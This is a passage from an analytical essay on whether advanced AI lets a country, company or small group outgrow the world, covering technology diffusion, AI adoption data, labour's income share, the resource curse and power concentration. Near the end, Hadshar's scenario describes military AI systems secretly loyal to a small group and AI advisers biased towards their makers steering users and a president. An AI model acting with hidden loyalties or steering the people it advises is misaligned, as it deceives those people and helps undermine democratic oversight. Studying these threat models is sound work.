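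Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies might gradually buy the foreign factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy American technology. Kokotajlo's point about leaks also applies here. If people do the copying and AI does the inventing, the copies may be out of date before they are finished. But foreign companies could also copy faster by renting American AI or using slightly older AI of their own. A later section sets out RAND's model of the balance between copying and the growth that a lead brings.

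The last objection is that members of a bloc may not trust each other. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If people foresee this, they may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, as people do when they join a coup, or they might use AI to make binding promises. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away.

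He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies extend their current chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy might also try this. He is unsure whether copying would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of world output.

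### Taking resources in space

A country that had outgrown the rest of the world might still lose its lead once it reached the limits of what technology can do, because its growth would slow and other countries would catch up. Davidson thinks the country could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled most of the rest would have an economy far larger than any on the planet.

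Suppose a country produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system's energy. Its share hasn't increased, but keeping it no longer depends on having better technology, because other countries could learn everything it knew and still have only a tenth of the energy. A country that wasn't already dominant could become so this way only if it could claim a larger share of the energy than its share of world output, for example if 60% of output were enough to seize more than 90% of the energy. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not try to settle the question. Rivals that expected it to happen would have a strong reason to interfere.

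### Whether a single company could do it

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but "surprisingly plausible", that one company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first have to become the only supplier of frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its rivals did and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to use its advantage in AI to build factories and machines before another company caught up.

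The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, by Davidson's rough estimate. If the company bought $1 trillion worth and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson expects machines to take about a year to double in number soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after nine months. With a three-year lead, the company could succeed if its machines doubled about every four months and the rest of the world's capital did not grow in the meantime. Davidson later became less sceptical, because the company might have far better AI than the first AGI by the time the race to build machines began. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening while it acquired more industrial power than any state.

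Christiano made a similar calculation in a contribution to Grace's discussion. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. When a reader replied that the team could steal instead, Christiano said he thought someone was more likely to take a dominant company's assets by force. He agreed that a very rapid jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. He has since said that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

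### From a larger economy to control

Davidson deliberately leaves out military action, which matters because a much larger economy does not necessarily let a country dominate others. A poor country with nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike can still deter an attack. Aschenbrenner expects advanced AI to give a military advantage that is decisive even against nuclear weapons, but that is a claim about future weapons and defences, which economic growth alone does not establish.

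*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that AI could in theory give a state a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States could gain one soon enough to justify the effort. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get what it wanted. Even the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have used stone-age weapons to drive off outsiders. Mateusz acknowledges that modern states have had little to gain from contact with the islanders. The example is therefore better evidence of what states will do within limits they find morally acceptable than of what they could do if they cared only about winning.

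A state's victory would not determine who within it had control. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a powerful technology from those who decide how to use it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The military controlled the project and ultimately answered to American voters, who were about a tenth of the world's adults. If the small group in Davidson's coup scenario took over, its country could outgrow the rest of the world while most of its citizens lost political power.

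## The view that using a technology widely matters more than inventing it first

The Japanese companies that took the market for home video recorders from Ampex also succeeded in computer chips. In 1986 Japan overtook the United States in worldwide chip sales, and many people in both countries expected its whole economy to do the same. But Japan's income per person stopped catching up with America's in the 1990s. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this happened because the United States led in using computers, even though Japan led in making them and their parts.

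*The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) develops this view into a general theory of why some great powers overtake others, and tests it on three industrial revolutions. If Ding is right, a country can gain a great deal from a technology invented elsewhere, even when the country that invented it gains little.

### Leading sectors or widespread use

Ding argues against an older account, in which a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, called *leading sectors*. The country invents first, sells to the rest of the world and collects monopoly profits until others catch up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who attributes past dominance to "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

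In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding stresses spreading a general-purpose technology such as electricity through nearly every part of the economy, rather than inventing it first. This takes decades because factories need new layouts, workers need new skills, and other inventors have to develop devices that use the technology.

| | Leading-sector account | Ding's account |
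|---|---|---|
| When a country pulls ahead | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| What its advantage is | Inventing first and keeping the profits | Spreading the technology faster and further |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | Across many industries, old and new |
| Which skills it needs most | Specialists in the new industry | Large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Simple arithmetic shows why breadth can matter so much. An industry adds to national productivity growth roughly in proportion to its size:

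contribution = share of the economy × productivity growth in the industry.

If a new industry makes up 4% of the economy and its productivity rises by 10% a year, it adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth. A technology that raises productivity by only 1% a year, but in industries that make up 70% of the economy, adds 0.7 points. This example leaves out the new industry's benefits to its customers, such as cheap chips. But foreign customers can buy the chips too, so these benefits do not necessarily put the inventing country ahead.

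### Britain, America and Japan

According to the leading-sector account, cotton mattered most in the first industrial revolution. British inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, and by the 1830s cotton goods made up about half of the country's exports. Ding objects that British industry as a whole surged later than one would expect if the cotton inventions had driven its growth. He considers iron more important. It became much cheaper after the 1780s and went into machines, engines, bridges and rails for many industries.

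Some of the inventions Britain used were first made elsewhere. In 1799 the Frenchman Nicolas-Louis Robert patented a machine for making paper in a continuous roll, but engineers in England made it a commercial success. Ding thinks Britain's advantage was its large pool of mechanics who could build, adapt and repair such machines.

In the second industrial revolution, both the United States and Germany overtook Britain as industrial powers. Germany had the more impressive leading sector. An English chemist, William Perkin, discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made the great majority of the world's synthetic dyes. Even so, the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to *interchangeable manufacture*, in which machine tools cut parts so accurately that any copy of a part fits any copy of the product. The method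 began in gun-making and spread to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges and technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers of average ability, while Germany was particularly good at training chemists.

Electricity came into wide use too late to explain America's rise. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first power stations, and that their share took about another twenty years to reach half. At first, many owners replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

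Japan is the most useful of Ding's cases, because the two accounts predict different outcomes. Between 1960 and 1990, leading sectors grew faster in Japan than in the United States, so on the older theory Japan should have overtaken it. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and the gap grew in the 1990s. Ding links this to a shortage of computer scientists in Japan, where universities had done less to broaden training in software.

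Japan's case is good evidence that leading in the new industries is not enough, but weaker evidence that wide use made the difference. Japan's property and share prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, which would have held back growth however widely its offices used computers. American companies also regained much of their industrial lead in the same decade, most famously with Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors, so the American recovery also fits the leading-sector explanation. Ding considers this objection, as well as explanations based on military threats and on differences between types of capitalism.

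A wider problem is deciding which technologies count. Many historians would choose steam rather than iron as the general-purpose technology of the first industrial revolution, and Ding shows that scholars' lists of leading sectors also conflict. Because there are only a few industrial revolutions to study, a theorist who chooses the technology after the outcome is known can easily fit the theory to the result. Meacci notes that Ding's 2024 book adds statistical analysis to the case studies. This helps, but it doesn't increase the number of revolutions available to study.

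### Why some armed forces can use a new weapon and others cannot

The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes a related argument about war in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He thinks whether an armed force adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much the force must reorganise to use it. Wealth helps with the cost, but it isn't enough to get officers to give up familiar methods, careers and ranks.

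| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly to almost everyone | Favours new or flexible organisations, even poor ones |
| Expensive | Spreads to rich states | Spreads to very few, and early users keep a long advantage |

The aircraft carrier was expensive and disruptive. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But the new Royal Air Force took over the navy's aircraft that year, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. British admirals mostly saw carrier aircraft as scouts and helpers for the battleships.

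The American navy spent the same years working out how to fight with carriers. It set up an aviation bureau in 1921, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers with aviation training, so pilots could hope to reach senior rank. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a successful mock attack on the Panama Canal. Japan also learned to use carriers as its main striking force, and sent six of them against Pearl Harbor in 1941. Within about twenty years, both countries had overtaken Britain, which had invented the carrier.

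After defeating Japan, the United States kept its advantage in carriers for decades. The Soviet Union did not have a carrier for conventional jets until about 1990, more than seventy years after *Argus*, and relied on submarines and missiles to threaten American ships. It may have waited partly because a land power had less use for carriers, so the delay doesn't show that the Soviet navy couldn't adopt them.

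Horowitz's theory therefore gives followers less reason for optimism than Ding's. Britain lost its head start because using carriers was harder than inventing them. For the same reason, the United States kept its lead once it had learned to use them. A rival could see a carrier from the air and even buy an old one, but it would still lack thirty years of practice in running flight decks.

### Arriving sooner, but using less

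Data on many countries allow a broader test than data on a few great powers. In a working paper whose abstract appears in Glenbrook's *Technology Adoption*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention. They adopted newer technologies faster than older ones, and differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

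Like a lead between rivals, a delay in adopting technology means a gap in capability. If the best technology improves by 2% a year, it is about 2.5 times as productive as the technology of a country 47 years behind. Cutting the delay to ten years reduces the factor to 1.2. If delays alone explained the gap between rich and poor countries, shorter delays should have brought poor countries much closer to rich ones.

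Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries did start adopting technologies sooner, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. A country may have had tractors for as long as its neighbour and still have only a tenth as many per farm. In a much simplified form,

log of use at time t = a + f(t − D),

where D is the delay in years, f is the usual path of adoption and a is the intensity of use. A longer delay moves the whole curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down. A country whose curve has moved down stays behind even after every country has had the technology for a century.

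Comin and Mestieri conclude that delays in adopting technologies account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and that differences in how intensively technologies were used account for the divergence in the twentieth. Their related study of 15 technologies found that differences in intensity accounted for about 40% of the variation in income per person.

These results fit Ding's view that the extent of use matters. They do not prove that use makes countries rich, because rich countries can also afford more machines, and good schools or governments may raise both income and use. Intensive use may be one of the ways such advantages raise income.

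Countries that start late often adopt a technology faster, as an earlier section described. But Tankwa and colleagues also found that the ranking of countries has become more rigid, particularly in information and communication technology. Both can be true if followers move quickly once they start but the same countries keep starting first. Which countries led in adoption depended on income per person, government effectiveness, population and distance from the inventor. The role of distance makes it harder to separate inventing and using sharply, because it suggests that being near the source of a technology helps a country use it early.

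### What slows the use of AI

Ding's thesis extends his theory to the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a more general argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI a transformative general-purpose technology, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will.

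Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. The researchers want to ask whether AI could still speed up medicine if computer simulations replaced some tests or regulators worked differently. They think a country that reforms its institutions could gain more from the same models than one that does not.

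Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes can endanger people. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that superintelligent AI could bring changes unlike those of earlier technologies, in which case we could learn little about AI from the decades that factories took to electrify.

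### Who uses AI most

Some of the most detailed figures on AI use by country come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its Economic Index adjusts use for population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the working-age population.

A score of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Australia ranked first in the June 2026 edition, at more than six times the use its population would predict, according to Tarre's *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*.

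A country's total use of a technology may not show how widely its people use it. In November 2025, India accounted for 5.8% of all use of the Claude app, second only to the United States, according to an Anthropic brief on India. The country's population is so large that it can be one of the world's largest markets for Claude even if most Indians use it rarely or never.

The gap between countries in use per person does not seem to be closing. Anthropic (2026) found in its March 2026 edition that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in the previous edition. US states were still becoming more alike, but more slowly than before. Anthropic expected them to reach roughly equal use per person in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

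Income explains much of the difference in AI use between countries, but probably not all of it. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compared more than 70 countries where people use ChatGPT most. It found that some used three times as much advanced reasoning per person as others, and that a typical heavy user used about seven times as much as a typical user. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, shortages of data and skills, and weak management and institutions among the obstacles in poorer countries. It argues that these countries can gain most by adapting cheap AI tools to local languages and particular tasks, instead of building frontier models.

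Each company's figures cover only its own product, so a country may score low because its people prefer a competitor. Claude use is a particularly poor guide to AI use in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. Both companies also have a commercial interest in persuading governments that their citizens should use more AI. Still, the pattern resembles what Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies. AI has reached most countries within a few years of its release, but countries differ widely in how much people use it and for what.

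Practice may widen those differences. Anthropic's March edition compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was three points among people doing the same kinds of task, and four after Anthropic also adjusted for country, model and type of use. If people learn by using AI, early users could keep pulling ahead, much as the American navy did with carriers. But people who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it within six months, and Anthropic used Claude itself to judge whether each conversation had succeeded.

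Companies adopting AI face the same problem as the factory owners who bought one big electric motor. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often required reorganising jobs and workplaces. Interviewees described few layoffs but said their companies were hiring less. Because all the companies were already customers, the interviews offer little evidence about why other firms hold back.

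### If AI can do the work of adoption

Ding's theory depends on a shortage of skilled people. Britain needed mechanics, America needed mechanical engineers and Japan needed more computer scientists, and training them took a generation. A country that can rent AI engineers may not have to wait, because an AI system could study a company's records, rewrite its software, connect it to new tools and teach its staff to use them. Kapoor and colleagues describe an extreme form of this belief, which they call technological determinism, in which superintelligence will remove any obstacle it meets.

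How far adoption could speed up depends on how much of the work AI cannot do. Let h be the share of the original time that people and institutions must still take, and let AI do everything else s times as fast. Then

new time / old time = h + (1 − h) / s.

Computer scientists know this as *Amdahl's law*. For a technology that would once have taken 30 years to spread, it gives the following results.

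| Share that AI cannot speed up | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 8.4 years | 6.2 years |
| 5% | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

If trials, negotiations and building power lines take up half the time needed for adoption, better AI eventually does little to speed it up. If they take up only a twentieth, adoption could take less time than a government needs to train its first class of engineers. Nobody knows the right figure for the economy as a whole, and it surely varies, since a software company has fewer obstacles than a hospital.

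People already seem to leave more of the work to AI. In the June 2026 edition from Anthropic (2026), someone writing a blog post or article in an ordinary Claude conversation typically went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks by itself, the typical session for the same kind of writing needed one instruction. On average, people in poorer countries also put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points higher than people in rich countries did. AI might help them get around a shortage of experts, or it might replace more of what they now do for a living. The people surveyed were all regular Claude users, so they may not be typical of their countries.

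Anthropic is a useful test case because its staff have early access to strong AI and few reasons to resist it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson, and individual employees' output rose as they took up new AI tools. So AI can speed up a company that has reorganised itself around it.

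Even there, people became the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have therefore built tools to monitor the agents, which saves reading but requires them to trust what they have not checked. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced. Much of the work of changing an organisation is open-ended, because managers may not know for years whether a new structure was a good idea.

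If the bottleneck does loosen, followers will not necessarily gain. A poor country could rent skills that would otherwise take it decades to build, but it would depend on the seller and still need electricity and working institutions. The leading AI company can use its internal models months before it sells them. Britain invented the flat-decked carrier but lost the advantage because its navy was slow to reorganise. A company whose AI also did the reorganising would have a head start in using its invention as well as in making it.

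## The view that households get the products but lose income and power

An AI system that could both invent a technology and put it to use would do much of the work that households now do for a living. On this view, households might get cheap access to almost everything but have little income compared with the owners of the machines and little say over what those owners did.

If wages fall by 80% and prices fall by 90%, a family that lives on its wages can buy twice as much. But if the economy's output has meanwhile grown a hundredfold, the family's share of it is only a fiftieth of what it was. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create doesn't rule this out, because it covers how innovators and buyers split the gains, not how buyers earn their money.

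Workers can lose income even if the leader loses its lead. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, modelled an economy with three kinds of workers. In their model, as AI improves, wages fall for people whose work it can do, such as translators and routine coders. Wages rise in line with national output for people it cannot replace, such as doctors, and faster than output for the engineers who build it. A company with a monopoly keeps AI expensive, so other firms use less of it and the wages of replaceable workers fall less. Competition makes AI cheaper for users and raises total output, but it lowers replaceable workers' wages further because they have to compete with the lower price.

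### When machines replace workers instead of helping them

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital (machines, buildings and everything else productive besides labour) has needed people to work with it. As the rich accumulated more hammers per worker, for example, each hammer earned less and the wages of people who could use one rose. Robots that can do the whole job would not need workers, so accumulating more of them would not have to lower returns or raise wages in this way.

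How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker. A standard production function with equal weights on capital (K) and labour (L) is

Y = (½K^θ + ½L^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1) / σ.

If each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, then

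capital's income / labour's income = (K / L)^θ.

Suppose an economy has equal amounts of capital and labor, each earning half of all income, and every worker then gets 100 times as much capital. If σ is 2, θ is 0.5 and the ratio of capital income to wages rises to 100^0.5, or 10, so capital earns 91% of all income. If σ is 0.5, θ is −1 and the ratio falls to 1/100, so capital's share drops to about 1%.

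| Elasticity (σ) | Capital's share | Output | Wage per worker | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 2 times | 3.9 times | 0.04 times |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 91% | 30 times | 5.5 times | 55 times |

Wages rise in every row, even the last, where labour's share has fallen to 9%, so a falling share need not mean falling pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models AI and ordinary equipment separately, finds that labour's share starts to fall once the elasticity between AI and labour passes 1, but that wages fall only when it is above about 3. David Ricardo concluded in the early nineteenth century, however, that machinery could lower wages while raising national output, as the economist Paul Krugman explains. A later section looks at what happened to wages in that period.

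Most evidence suggests that σ has been low. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the question as unsettled. It also warns that housing and higher price markups may account for much of the measured rise in capital's share of income, which would make the rise poor evidence that machines have begun to replace workers. Past estimates can't settle the argument, because Trammell and Patel claim that AI and robots will change σ once they can do essentially all work.

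If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house in Kansas City to gain little from automation. They expect the largest gains to go to start-ups, which small investors usually can't buy into. Privately held firms had 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now have 19%.

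Trammell and Patel think the income Gini could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and know-how that make their plentiful labour more productive.

### The intelligence curse

People who no longer earned much might also lose influence over governments and companies. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations have economic reasons to look after people. A state that relies on taxes collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and free to start businesses, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A company that needs skilled staff offers them high pay and parental leave. Citizens can also vote leaders out or threaten to revolt,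 but Drago and Laine think much of citizens' bargaining power comes from being economically useful.

AI then removes the need for their work, beginning with the lowest ranks of large companies. Firms first hire fewer juniors, because existing staff can use AI to do the juniors' work. Layoffs follow, perhaps during a recession, and later AI replaces managers too. Drago and Laine accept that regulation and unions could slow this, and that jobs built on prestige or personal contact might last longer.

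As wages shrink, governments collect less income tax and depend more on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine regard a shift from the OECD average towards figures like Norway's and Saudi Arabia's as a sign that the curse has begun.

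A school then no longer pays for itself through its pupils' future taxes. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that somebody still has to pay those teachers, and that a government with no need for educated workers would have little reason to. A government that still taxed its AI companies heavily to support the public might fall behind rival states that did not.

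Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, makes a similar argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), but presents it as an unlikely but extreme outcome (a tail risk). Carvalho argues that elites and workers have depended on each other throughout history. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have no reason to support public education or a basic income, whether or not a few companies dominated the AI industry. People might also stop learning skills that AI had made unprofitable, which would make them even easier to replace.

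The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people will lose government support once governments lose the incentive to provide it. Democracies already spend heavily on pensions and health care for people who will never work again, which makes little sense as an investment in future taxpayers. This spending has political support because pensioners vote and most younger people hope to become pensioners themselves. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives, but they think incentives shape societies in the long run. As evidence, they cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, and that industrial states gave people more freedom and education when industry made both useful.

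### What happened in countries that live on oil

Oil gives a government income that hardly depends on what its citizens earn, so oil-rich states come closest to testing this view. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly over $8,000 per person in income from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

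Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats spend on the public when they fear losing power. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that fear, since a government could use the technology to detect plots early and could put down an uprising with drones.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a broader review of the research, found strong evidence that oil helps autocratic governments stay in power. An analysis that combined 29 studies found that oil reduces democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully changed from autocracy to democracy. Other natural resources are not consistently linked with autocracy. According to Brookings' *Book Review* of Ross's *The Oil Curse*, oil-rich developing countries were about as autocratic as other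 developing countries until 1980, but have since become 50% more likely to have an autocratic ruler.

Sceptics suspect that bad government may increase oil production, rather than the other way round, for example because badly governed countries pump their oil faster. Ross answers that dictatorship and war put off oil companies, so countries with these problems find and produce less oil than they otherwise would. Relative to their area, rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining as developing countries do. Other researchers think particular events in the Middle East and North Africa explain the apparent worldwide link between oil and autocracy, although Russia, Angola and Gabon are also oil-rich autocracies. The link appeared only around 1980, which suggests that it depends on circumstances as well as on oil.

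The evidence on existing democracies is more relevant to the United States, and it is mixed. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such effect. A few find that oil helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms other democracies. The finding that oil keeps autocrats in power is more relevant to China.

Norway is the best-known counterexample. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an effective legal system. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine agree that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government, but doubt that many countries could build such institutions quickly.

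Norway's experience may also be less reassuring than it looks, because oil did not replace Norwegian workers. Most of the state's revenue still came from outside the oil industry, and the government still needed people to staff its ministries and army. Norway's experience is good evidence that a strong democracy can share a windfall, but not that citizens would keep their influence if nobody needed their work.

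### Cheap agents, better agents and political control

Most products are just as useful to their owner no matter what other people have. That is less true of AI agents, which can negotiate, buy or apply for things on people's behalf. If a tenant's agent gets better at negotiating but the landlord's improves more, the rent may still go up.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect people to differ in whether they have an AI agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They cite studies in which a company's sophisticated agent consistently outperformed a customer's weaker one. A firm that can afford thousands of agents could flood a public consultation with comments, or test many more ideas than a small competitor.

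The same technology could also make people more equal. Once a cheap agent can fill in a benefits form correctly, a more expensive one adds little, and poorer people who struggle with the paperwork would gain most. Sharp and colleagues think "good enough" agents might spread widely as prices fall, and could compare prices and spot deceptive offers for everyone. But a good enough agent helps less in a lawsuit or an election campaign, where the result depends on how good the other side's agent is.

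In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar extends the argument to political control. Large projects now need many people, who have to be persuaded or at least paid, and who can refuse to take part. Amazon, for example, needs about 1.5 million people. A small group with enough AI workers could carry out large projects without most of the people they now require.

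Hadshar describes several ways such a group might then take control. It could seize a government directly, for example by building military AI systems secretly loyal to it. It could become so rich that governments depended on it for revenue. It could also make it harder for others to see what was happening, through secrecy, AI-driven lobbying or AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them. Each would make the others easier, since money buys influence, and controlling a government brings in more money.

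In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the government puts American AI development under a secret council on which Apex has a third of the seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. Everyone has access to AI, but people with the right connections use the best systems, while most citizens get "limited consumer versions". When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster. Most people get their AI from the companies they would need to oppose, and the AI advisers they consult also argue for the merger.

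The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. Hadshar says the effect of AI on people's ability to understand events is the least studied part of the argument. Hadshar also gives several reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may speed up its own development only a little, which would let rivals catch up. Competition for customers may keep bringing the public better models. Most people who are powerful today would also lose out if a small group took over, so they would resist it.

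### What could keep income and power with households

Human work could keep its value in an economy full of AI if some essential tasks still needed a person. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that labour would then keep a stable share of income in the long run. Output would depend on the scarce people who did the remaining work, while AI would become so plentiful that its share of income fell towards zero, much as capital's does in the first row of the table.

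For this to happen, the tasks must be essential, not just ones people prefer a human to do, because customers can give up a preference if it costs too much. Displaced workers must also be able to learn the tasks, or the income will go to someone else. Even then, the transition could be hard. Drago and Laine cite a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall sharply while the range of tasks only people can do is shrinking, and recover later if it stops shrinking. If AI takes over every essential task, labour's share of income goes to zero.

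Spreading ownership of capital could support households even if wages disappeared. Growiec and colleagues discuss *universal basic capital*, under which everyone has a right to part of the income from capital. Suppose that, in the last row of the table, a public fund owned a fifth of the capital and divided the income from it equally among the workers. Each would receive 11 times the original wage from the fund, twice what they would then earn by working. Private owners would still get about 73% of all income, so people could be far better off while the economy remained very unequal.

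Such a fund must stop people from selling their rights, or many would soon have none. It must also own the assets that earn the money. Growiec and colleagues expect these to be chips and robots in the long run, rather than AI software. A fund limited to public companies would also miss start-ups. Someone has to give the fund shares or pay for the assets it buys.

A country that imports its AI has another problem, because foreigners may own much of what replaces its workers. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a foreign owner reinvests its income until it owns all of a country's capital. This extreme result is almost inevitable in the model because the owner can invest only in that country.

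Voters could also leave ownership as it is and tax the owners. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one respect than today, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. Growiec and colleagues think a tax on AI services could reduce inequality at first but would become irrelevant as AI's share of income fell, while a tax on capital would keep working. If the revenue paid for a basic income, that income would have to rise with the income from capital, and the owners would have a reason to lobby against the increases.

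Capital can also move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100% a year, it would take less than a year. They conclude that governments would have to agree on a tax to contain inequality, and that a country that attracted enough capital might grow too strong for the others to punish.

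Taxes and public funds both depend on voters keeping their power. Drago and Laine want to protect that power by developing AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour essential forever is hopeless. They suggest that political power can also rest on the ability to destroy, which advanced technology may give many people. That would be a dangerous basis for democracy, and a government with robot soldiers and good surveillance might be able to suppress the threat.

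Such laws will probably be easiest for voters to pass while governments still need their work and taxes, but there may be little profit to share then. Jackson and Kanik find that an AI monopoly's profits are at first too small to compensate the workers it displaces, so a government would also have to tax the well-paid people who build AI. As AI improves, a tax on profits alone eventually raises enough. Voters could pass a tax early, when it would raise little, but they would still need enough power to stop the owners from repealing it once it raised much more.

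## When a lead shrinks and when it grows: a formal model

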